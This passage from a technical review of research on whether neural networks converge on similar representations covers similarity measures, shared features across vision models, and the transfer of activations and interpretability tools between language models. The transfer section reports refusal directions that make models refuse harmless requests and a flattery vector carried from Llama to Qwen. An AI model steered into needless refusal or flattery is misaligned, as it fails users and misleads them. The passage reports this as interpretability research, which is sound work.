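The number of inputs also affects what mKNN measures. If a collection of photographs includes only a few animals, a dog's ten nearest neighbours may just be other animals. In a much larger collection, all ten may be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, so two networks have to agree on much finer distinctions to get the same score.

*Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that agreement between vision and language models falls sharply on larger collections unless k grows in proportion. Shi and colleagues measured the effect with k = 10 on sets of 256 to 16,384 images. The median mKNN for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 on the smallest set to 0.0085 on the largest, where two models shared about one neighbour for every 12 images. Chance agreement fell even faster, so the median rose from about 2.3 to about 14 times the chance level.

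Pairs of vision models lost less agreement as the sets grew, and pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed lost almost none. When k was a fixed fraction of the number of images, scores were nearly stable, and results for k = 10 and k = 100 differed by at most 4%. Vision and language models therefore agree much more on broad groups of inputs than on fine distinctions within them. Scores from different studies are comparable only if k is a similar fraction of the number of inputs.

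### Which inputs are linked and how far apart they are

Gröger and colleagues compared mKNN, which is local and ignores exact distances, with CKA, which is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separated these two differences by introducing a global measure that ignores exact distances.

They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. With n inputs, a tree has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two networks' trees have in common. You and colleagues also made stricter versions of this measure and of mKNN, in which each shared link counts for

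exp( −|log(d_A / d_B)| / τ ),

where d_A and d_B are its lengths in the two networks after rescaling. Here τ sets how much disagreement the measure tolerates. If the lengths differ by 10%, the link counts for 0.91 when τ = 1 but for almost nothing when τ = 0.01.

After calibration, vision and language models with more capacity generally agreed more on both neighbours and tree links. As You and colleagues required closer agreement on distances, the scores on both measures fell and the trends flattened. They conclude that networks converge on which inputs are related, locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those inputs are.

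The tree is less global than it appears, however, because it always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the example of six photographs, the two trees share three of their five links, one within each pair of photographs, even though the networks disagree about how the pairs are arranged. In 136 real pairs of vision and language models, Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of shared links were nearest-neighbour links. The remaining links matched more often than chance in nearly every pair, so there is some global agreement, but the evidence that it grows with model size is weak.

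### Why neighbours could agree when distances do not

Bangachev and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the linear representation hypothesis, in which the features are attributes of the input, such as "dog" and "snow". If the attributes' directions are nearly perpendicular, the inner product of two inputs is approximately

Σ over shared attributes of (strength in the first input) × (strength in the second).

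Inputs that share many attributes will be neighbours in any network that represents those attributes. The distances between them can still differ, because networks can weight the attributes differently. For example, a network that gives more weight to snow will place two snowy scenes closer together than one that gives more weight to dogs.

If this account is right, separating out the attributes should make networks look more alike. Bangachev and colleagues extracted features with sparse autoencoders and found that these features were often more similar across image and text models than the original vectors were. Across text models, the representations of frequent English words were more similar than those of rare words, which fits the idea that some of the differences between models are noise from limited training data.

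Bangachev and colleagues also question whether the effect of width is only a statistical artefact. They found that learned directions overlapped less in wider networks, which should reduce interference and make the representations truly more similar. Width could therefore increase both the chance score and the real similarity. This does not undermine the calibration, because shuffling uses the networks' actual vectors rather than assuming they are random.

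The training objective can also change distances without changing their order. In a simplified model with unlimited data, Shi and colleagues proved that networks trained with two different contrastive objectives rank all distances identically. (Contrastive training brings matching examples together and pushes others apart.) The squared distances in the second network are

D_B = 2(1 − e^(−D_A/(2t))),

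where D_A is the squared distance in the first and t is a setting of the objective. With t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73. Every input keeps the same neighbours, but CKA is below 1.

Real networks differ in more ways than this. Shi and colleagues first fitted a straight line to the relationship between distances in vision models and distances in language models. Allowing any increasing curve instead explained at most about another 0.1% of the disagreement. Most of the remaining disagreement was about which inputs are further apart.

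Some differences in distance may be unrelated to the data. A linear autoencoder computes WEx, where E turns the input x into a representation and W turns it back. Replacing E with VE and W with WV⁻¹, for any invertible matrix V, leaves every output the same but can change the distances between representations. In Shi and colleagues' experiments with ordinary gradient descent, V depended on the random starting weights, and none of 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99, however much data they had. With a penalty on large weights and enough data, the runs agreed. So a low CKA between networks trained on the same task and data does not necessarily mean that they learned different things.

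High similarity doesn't show what the networks represent, either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply an old problem from the philosophy of mind. If a state usually occurs when a dog is present but also when a horse is present in poor light, correlation alone can't show whether it represents dogs or "dogs, or horses in poor light". Two networks could share this state, along with its errors, and score as very similar. Landau and Keren argue that deciding between these interpretations requires knowing what the rest of the network uses the state for. Similarity scores don't measure this, so they can't show that networks are converging on reality rather than on similar useful patterns.

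### Dimensions shared by 162 vision models

A single score also does not reveal which properties two networks share. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, addressed this by breaking each network's similarities into parts that people could inspect. They gave 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object to 162 vision models and recorded the activations of the second-to-last layer. For each model, they calculated the similarity S_ij of every two images on a scale from 0 to 1, then looked for 50 non-negative numbers per image such that

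S_ij ≈ w_i1 w_j1 + w_i2 w_j2 + … + w_i50 w_j50.

Each of the 50 terms is a dimension. One dimension might have high values for food and near-zero values for everything else. To compare two models, the researchers paired their dimensions one to one, measured how similar each pair's values were across the images, and corrected for chance by shuffling. A dimension's universality score is its average similarity to its partners in the other 161 models.

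The 8,100 scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54, with a median of 0.22. Repeating the analysis on the same model gave a typical similarity of only 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached about 64% of the practical maximum. Because each score is an average, a dimension found in identical form in a quarter of the models and nowhere else would score about 0.25, and so would one that had a weak match in every model.

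Online raters then looked at the top 64 images for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged whether the images shared a meaning, an appearance, both or neither. They found no common property in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. Of the most universal dimensions, 80% grouped images by meaning, alone or together with appearance. The raters' judgements were only moderately consistent, but a separate measure supports them. The most universal dimensions varied mainly between kinds of object, and the least universal mainly among images of the same kind.

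The dimensions that people cannot interpret also matter to how a model represents images. Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the remaining ones reproduced the model's similarities between images. The correlation between this loss and universality was 0.01, so model-specific dimensions mattered as much as universal ones. A catalogue of shared, interpretable features would therefore leave out much of how each model arranges images. Some of the uninterpretable dimensions could be mixtures of clearer features, because the method cannot separate features stored in superposition.

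Architecture did not clearly affect universality among 64 models trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The differences between convolutional networks, transformers and two other designs were not statistically significant, although the uncertainty was wide enough to allow a moderate effect. This is good evidence that convolutional and transformer classifiers can share high-level dimensions, but not that they share circuits.

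A model's average universality was almost uncorrelated with its size (0.08) or accuracy (−0.04). If capable networks converge, we would expect more capable models to have more in common with the rest, so the result does not support the idea that capacity causes convergence. It does not directly contradict Huh and colleagues, because average universality measures similarity to the whole collection, including weak models, rather than similarity among the strongest.

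The training task had a clearer effect. The collection included 25 convolutional networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different task. Those that classified objects or scenes had the most universal dimensions, and the one trained to remove noise had the least universal. All 25 scored low compared with the full collection. This fits the idea that a single narrow task leaves many representations possible, though these networks also learned from a narrower range of images than most of the others. Training data also mattered in one extreme case, where a network trained only on faces scored about half as high as similar networks trained on varied objects.

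The result for noise removal is interesting because diffusion models also learn to remove noise. However, Mahner and colleagues list supervised, self-supervised and vision–language training objectives, plus one untrained network, but not image generation. The closest cases are the networks trained to remove noise, fill in missing regions or reconstruct their input. These are much smaller than modern diffusion models and learned from far fewer kinds of image, so whether generators share the universal dimensions is still unknown. Yu and colleagues compared the diffusion transformer SiT with DINOv2 and found some agreement on neighbours, but they did not identify which properties the two models shared.

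Universality may partly reflect what matters to people and other primates. Models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in a region of the macaque brain that responds to objects (a correlation of 0.74). They were also better at predicting which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (0.76). When researchers further trained nine models to match human similarity judgements, universality rose in eight of them. This may be because brains and networks adapt to the same visual world, or because people chose the objects, the labels and most of the training tasks.

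### One dictionary for several models

Mahner and colleagues analysed each model separately and then looked for matches. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* describes a method that learns the shared features directly. Each model i has its own encoder, which turns its activations a_i into a list of feature strengths z, and its own decoder D_i, which turns the list back into activations. All the models use the same list of features, so entry 200, for example, should mean the same thing in each of them.

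At each training step, the program picks one model at random, encodes its activations for a batch of images, and tries to reconstruct the activations of every model from the result. The quantity to minimise is

‖a_1 − D_1 z‖ + ‖a_2 − D_2 z‖ + ‖a_3 − D_3 z‖,

where z comes from the chosen model and can have only a few non-zero entries. A feature that appears in only one model helps with only one of the three terms, so the training favours features that several models share.

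The researchers applied the method to the final layers of DINOv2, the caption-trained SigLIP and a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. The shared features ranged from colours and curves to animal parts and crowds of faces. Some did not appear when the researchers trained an ordinary SAE on each model separately. These features may be real but hard to find in a single model, or joint training may have created them by rewarding any direction that helps predict the other models.

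The shared dictionary also lets us compare how different models represent one feature. Feature visualisation for the same entry of z produces one image per model, and differences between these images suggest what each model associates with the feature. The images can mislead, as they may have for InceptionV1's cat and car unit.

In this study, more universal features were also more important for reconstructing the models' activations, whereas Mahner and colleagues found almost no relationship between universality and importance. The training objective could explain part of the difference, because it favours using the dictionary's limited entries for features that work for all three models. The studies also measured importance differently. This study measured how well the features reproduced activations, while Mahner and colleagues measured how well the dimensions reproduced similarities between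 images.

To extend the method to image generators, researchers would need activations from every model for the same image. They could get these from a diffusion transformer by giving it a noisy version of a photograph. For a GAN generator, they would have to use generated images, as in the work on Rosetta neurons.

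## Moving internal states and tools from one model to another

Transfer experiments test whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers take a vector from one model (the donor), convert it to the coordinates of another (the recipient), insert it there and check whether the output changes as expected. This is a stronger test than measuring similarity, because the recipient's later layers may depend on details that a similarity score averages away. A high score shows only that the two networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

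A successful transfer shows little about the donor's representations unless the conversion is simple. A flexible map with enough training could compute the answer itself and output it in a form the recipient can use. A rotation cannot do this, because it leaves the distances between the donor's vectors unchanged.

### Putting France in place of Germany

In *Plato's Key* (November 2026), Cheng, Liu and colleagues used factual recall to test whether a vector from one model, the donor, can work in another, the recipient. The recipient normally completes "The capital of Germany is" with "Berlin". The researchers took the donor's vector at "France", converted it, and put it in place of the recipient's vector at "Germany". The transfer succeeded if the recipient then answered "Paris". They call the vector a key because it stands for the country, and the recipient's later layers still have to retrieve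 the capital from their own weights.

They converted a donor key z_A with the formula

ẑ_B = μ_B + s · R(z_A − μ_A),

where μ_A and μ_B are the two models' average keys, R is a rotation (or reflection) and s is a single number. R is the rotation that best lines up the two models' keys for a set of training facts, and s is the ratio of how widely the two sets of keys are spread. A direct calculation gives both, with no gradual training. As an invented example in two dimensions, let μ_A = (1, 1), μ_B = (0, 2) and s = 0.5, and let R be a quarter turn anticlockwise. The donor key (3, 1) differs from its average by (2, 0). The rotation turns this into (0, 2), scaling gives (0, 1), and adding the recipient's average gives (0, 3).

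The study covered 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, in 20 donor–recipient pairs. The 8,800 facts involved 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. The researchers fitted each map on fewer than 5,000 facts, used other facts to choose the layers, and tested the map on held-out subjects.

The median success rate was 41%, with a range of 34–46%. When the researchers inserted the recipient's own vector for "France", the median was 55%, so even a perfect conversion might often fail. Random rotations and other controls succeeded at most 2.2% of the time. In individual pairs, the donor's key worked between about 60% and 93% as often as the recipient's own. Keys did not always transfer well within a model family. In all five pairs of Qwen2.5 models, the donor's key worked less than 70% as often as the recipient's own, while GLM-4-9B's keys worked about 80%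 as often in Llama-3.1-8B as Llama's own.

More flexible maps rarely did better than the rotation. A small trained network did better in one pair of models and worse in 11. This could be because the models' keys are related by something close to a rotation, or because a few thousand facts are too few to fit a flexible map between vectors with thousands of numbers. Better evidence of a common arrangement is that converting keys from model A to B and then to C retained a median of 99% of the accuracy of converting directly from A to C. A rotation that used only 256 dimensions per model retained 74% of the full rotation's accuracy.

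### The limits of the sample and a broader reading

All 12 models are decoder-only transformers trained on text, so the experiment does not show whether a rotation could connect a language model to an image classifier or a generator. The main test also used only facts that both models could recall on their own. In a further test on facts that a recipient seemed to store but could not recall on its own, the recipient recalled 18% of them when given a donor's key. This suggests that some recall failures come from a poor key, but a donor's key can help only if the fact is already in the recipient's weights.

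Two days later, Andrew Trask, a researcher writing in a personal capacity, drew much broader conclusions in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis has been Validated* (2026). Trask takes the result to mean that "neural networks are converging on the same neurons", even when they learn from images instead of text. If so, Trask argues, AI companies are spending billions of dollars on near-copies of one another's models, progress will probably level off once models run out of new concepts, and mechanistic interpretability is probably solvable.

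The experiment does not support the claim about neurons. Cheng and colleagues moved one residual stream vector at a time and did not move any units or weights. If two models had the same units in a different order, reordering them would be enough to match them, whereas a rotation can mix every coordinate with every other. Dravid and colleagues' results are evidence against the claim, since few units matched even between Pythia models that differed only in their random seed. Trask also suggests that 99.99% of what a new model learns might already exist in earlier ones, but *Plato's Key* does not measure this, and agreement on facts that both models know is weak evidence of what a more capable model could learn.

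Separate evidence suggests that text and image representations differ by a rotation. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (LeCun, 2026) studies networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. LeCun proved that such networks, trained separately on different kinds of data, learn the same representation up to one rotation if each pair of views shows a single scene. With separately trained encoders, one rotation was enough to produce a working image captioner.

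Ordinary language models fit the theorem less well. LeCun treats next-token prediction as a case with poor views, because the views are parts of one document rather than two observations of one scene. On the same text, training with good views took 42 times fewer samples to reach the same alignment with image encoders. A text encoder with 109 million parameters aligned better with DINOv2 and CLIP than any language model tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters. The training objective can therefore matter more than size, and capable networks do not necessarily all converge equally well.

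### Carrying interpretability tools between models

If a rotation can carry a country from one model to another, a similar map might carry the tools that researchers build for one model. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, tested three such tools across all 110 ordered pairs of 11 instruction-tuned models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters:

- A refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it to a model's activations makes the model refuse harmless requests.
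- A correctness direction is the average difference between correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The researchers used it to choose among candidate answers.
- A sentiment probe separates positive reviews from negative ones.

They ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts and fitted a linear map from the source's activations to the target's. The map then converted the tool, with no labels from the target. They measured success as

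recovery = (effect of the carried tool − effect of no tool) / (effect of the target's own tool − effect of no tool).

The table gives average recovery, except for sentiment, where it gives the probe's accuracy. The target's own sentiment probes averaged 89.5%. TruthfulQA, like ARC, is a set of multiple-choice questions.

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
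|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts like the tool's | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |
| School mathematics problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. This control matters because Armstrong and colleagues cite an earlier study by Syed in which random directions changed behaviour about as much as the converted one. Model size made little difference once the map had suitable prompts. The refusal direction from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model recovered 101% of the effect in a 70-billion-parameter one.

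The right prompts matter because a linear map can learn only about directions in which its training data vary. Armstrong and colleagues express this as a coverage score. Let δ be the tool's direction in the source model, X the source's activations on the map's training prompts (minus their average), and λ the strength of the penalty on large weights in the map. The score is

c = ‖δS‖ / ‖δ‖, with S = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀX.

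Along each main direction of variation, S scales the tool by v/(v + λ), where v is the sum of the squared training values along that direction. As an invented example, suppose the tool is (3, 4), λ is 1, and v is 99 for the first coordinate and 1 for the second. S turns the tool into (2.97, 2), so c is about 0.72 and the carried tool no longer points in the right direction. If more prompts raise the second v to 19, S gives (2.97, 3.8) and c rises to 0.96.

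Carried refusal directions recovered 99% of the effect on average when coverage was at least 0.95, but 4% when it was below 0.8. Coverage of the ARC correctness direction was only 0.58, even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC, because that direction is applied to a question followed by a proposed answer and the map was fitted on questions alone. Coverage does not show which pairs of models correspond best. With the ordinary questions held fixed, it was almost uncorrelated with differences in refusal recovery between pairs (−0.05).

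For refusal, the 54% from ordinary questions is better evidence than the 102% that the source's own direction is meaningful in the target. To fit the map behind the 102%, the researchers ran the target on harmful and harmless requests, and as few as 16 of each were enough. Those activations can also be used to build the target's refusal direction directly, which recovered 97% of the effect. For correctness on ARC, by contrast, the target's unlabelled activations were useless by themselves (−14%), so the carried tool's 88% must depend on what the source supplied.

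Armstrong and colleagues counted a model as a target only if its own tool worked, since otherwise there was nothing to recover. All 11 models are again decoder-only transformers. Similar tools work on Mamba, but researchers built those from Mamba's own activations.

### Sparse autoencoders and other steering vectors

Armstrong and colleagues did not test whether SAEs or circuits carry over. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, had tried SAEs on pairs of models from one family. An SAE moved from a smaller model to a larger one did better than chance but clearly worse than one trained on the larger model. One reason is that the smaller model represents each token with fewer numbers, so its SAE can detect and write features in only part of the larger model's space. Starting further training from the transferred SAE still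 cut the computation needed by 30–50%.

They also passed the output of one model's lower layers to the upper layers of another. With GPT-2 small feeding GPT-2 medium, the prediction error was 3.08, almost the same as for GPT-2 small alone (3.07) and well above GPT-2 medium's 2.77. The larger model's upper layers could use the smaller model's states but could not make up for what those states lacked. With two Gemma-2 models, the combination did worse than either model on its own.

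*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that SAEs fail even when moved between versions of the same small transformer trained from different seeds, but work again after one rotation. At internal layers of Pythia-70m, the rotated SAEs explained 85–99% of the variation in the activations. The paper also criticises the common practice of comparing SAEs by matching the directions they write, because those directions can agree closely even when the half of the SAE that detects features fails on the new model.

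Results for steering vectors vary too. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) used a shared dictionary of features to transfer a flattery vector from a Llama model to a Qwen model, where it produced similar behaviour. Chen and colleagues found that vectors for changing the language of a reply transferred well for some languages and badly for others. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) summarises a larger study by Agarwal in which translated vectors succeeded in 71.0% of cases, a model's own vectors in 68.0% and the baseline in 65.7%. Because a model's own vectors beat the baseline by only 2.3 percentage points, the study had hardly any steering effect to transfer.

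### Translated states that fail

A close match between states does not guarantee that the receiving model can use them. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, trained a linear map to convert Pythia-160M's states into Pythia-410M's. The converted states had an average cosine similarity of 0.97 with the larger model's own. On a test of multi-step reasoning questions, the larger model's output contained the right answer 8.8% of the time. When the converted states replaced its own, this fell to 0.25%, and correcting their length raised it only to 0.76%. Passing the larger model's own states through the same procedure changed nothing, so the procedure did not cause the drop.

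At a cosine of 0.97, the error is still about a quarter as long as the vector itself (√(1 − 0.97²) ≈ 0.24). If the states for two questions differ by less than that, the error can obscure the difference. Converted states from the wrong questions did about as badly as those from the right ones, which fits this explanation. The task was also very hard for models this small, so a benefit would have been difficult to detect.

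In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, Cárdenas Piepereit (2026) made the test progressively harder. A small trained network converted one model's states into another's, and the first task was to identify which of 20 questions a converted state belonged to. Accuracy was 45–50% for three pairs of decoder-only models, but 5%, the same as chance, for a pair whose target was the encoder of FLAN-T5, which has two-way attention.

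The harder task was to insert the converted state into the target model and recognise the original question from the text that model generated. Only one of the three decoder pairs passed, with Qwen2-0.5B as the source and Phi-3-mini as the target. The text matched the right question in only seven of 30 trials (23.3%), compared with none when the inserted state came from a wrong question. The text was usually related to the question but did not answer it. For example, a question about the square of 9 led to a calculation of the area of a triangle.

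Both pairs with Mistral-7B as the target failed completely. But in *Plato's Key*, Llama's keys worked in a version of Mistral-7B 34% of the time, so Mistral can sometimes use another model's states. Cheng and colleagues inserted their recipients' own states for comparison. Cárdenas Piepereit did not do this with Mistral, so the failure could come from the conversion or from how the experiment inserted states and read the result. The failure with FLAN-T5 is a single case, and FLAN-T5 differs from the other models in its training as well as its attention.

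### Agreement before the answer

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) argue that language models share a way of reading problems but not a way of solving them. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 16 models, and made their main comparisons among 14 of them. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it.

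They also found that untrained models were more alike than trained ones, with a CKA of 0.864 against 0.612. Much of the similarity between language models could therefore come from their shared design. These scores are not corrected for chance similarity, which can be high for wide networks. Untrained models also shared more neighbours in this study (0.592 against 0.435), but Cárdenas Piepereit found that trained versions of Qwen2 and FLAN-T5 shared three to six times as many neighbours as untrained ones, even though CKA was far higher for the untrained models. An untrained network can preserve some of the similarities between its raw inputs, so two untrained networks may have similar representations without having learned anything. How similar these are probably depends on the inputs and on how alike the architectures are.

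The models agreed more on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work in similar ways, but they proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

Their most striking claim is that models share information about correctness without using it, but the evidence for this is limited. A probe trained on one model predicted whether another model would answer correctly with about 66% accuracy, only 3.2 points better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the directions the probe used from the activations changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another. But if the probe captured little information about correctness, removing those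 directions would change few answers even if the models do use that information. The 1.5% figure also rests on very few cases, because only five of the 800 problems were solved by all 14 models.

Even a better probe might be detecting how hard a question is. Models could share a representation of difficulty that plays no part in producing the answer. The correctness direction that Armstrong and colleagues transferred between models is different, because it is used to compare several answers to the same question. But they also used it only to read activations, not to change a model's answer.

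### Layer, task and measure

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in layer depth. The keys in *Plato's Key* come from the subject's last token, where earlier work found that models begin to recall a fact, and most of the refusal directions come from the middle layer. Models' representations are likely to still be similar in both places. Late layers prepare scores for each model's own vocabulary, so they have to work differently in models that split text into different tokens. Usama and Chang infer that findings about late layers are unlikely to transfer, but this seems too strong because the transferred correctness and sentiment tools worked at three quarters of the depth. Armstrong and colleagues also cite a study by Gorbett and Jana in which a linear map with a constant shift between final states preserved much of the models' behaviour.

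The tasks also differ greatly in how accurate a converted state must be. A key for France only has to be closer to the recipient's key for France than to its keys for other countries, and the recipient computes the rest. A refusal direction only has to change one behaviour in roughly the right way. Zhang and Xin replaced the states along a whole prompt, so the converted vectors had to preserve every detail that the remaining layers needed for several steps of reasoning. An error that doesn't matter in the first two cases could easily make the third fail.

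A linear map can work between two networks even when their CKA is low. Suppose 100 independent features vary equally in network A, and network B has the same features but one of them is enormously stretched. That feature dominates B's similarities, and CKA falls to about 1/√100, or 0.1. A linear map can undo the stretch exactly, although a rotation with one overall scale could not, so any linear tool could still move between the two networks. The CKA of 0.274 that Usama and Chang measured in late layers could therefore reflect different computations, different scaling or both. Fitting linear maps to the same layers and testing them by intervention would help distinguish these possibilities.

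### When two models have the same interpretation

Successful transfer does not show that two models use the same algorithm. Two networks could use different circuits to find the larger of two numbers and still use each other's representations of those numbers perfectly.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a formal test of whether models use the same algorithm that doesn't require a description of the algorithm. They define an interpretation as a high-level account of how a model does a task, and its implementations as all the networks that the account fits. Two interpretations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

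Nobody can list every implementation, so Sun and Toneva sample some. They alter parts of a model that do not belong to its circuit for the task, which gives variants with the same interpretation. Then they check whether a variant of model 1 is closer to another variant of model 1 than to a variant of model 2, and repeat the check starting from model 2. Closeness here means how well a linear map can convert each network's representations into the other's. If s is the number of times in n rounds that the model's own variant is at least as close, the score is

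congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

Each round has two checks. If the models are indistinguishable, the model's own variant is closer about half the time, so s/n and congruity are both about 1. If its own variant is always closer, s/n is 2 and congruity is 0.

The first test used transformers with hand-written algorithms, which decided whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries. Average congruity was 0.43 among the different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so the score can detect partial similarity as well as equivalence.

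Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Congruity scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.13 between the two families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them. The pattern held across models of very different sizes, so a small Pythia model might stand in for a much larger one on this task.

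Sun and Toneva also proved bounds that link the difference between two interpretations, d_interp, to the difference between the models' representations, d_repr. In simplified form,

(d_repr − errors) / (L + 1) ≤ d_interp ≤ d_repr + spread + errors,

where L measures how sharply representations can change when a circuit changes slightly, and the spread is how much the implementations of each interpretation can differ among themselves. A vague interpretation fits many different networks, so its spread is large and similar representations reveal little about whether two models share it. This puts in mathematical form a difficulty from the debate over modular addition.

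For GPT-2 and Pythia, the method still relied on circuits that other researchers had found, because it requires knowing which parts of a model can be safely altered. The bounds also assume that the two models give similar outputs on a shared task, which is possible for two language models but not for a classifier that outputs a label and a generator that outputs a picture.
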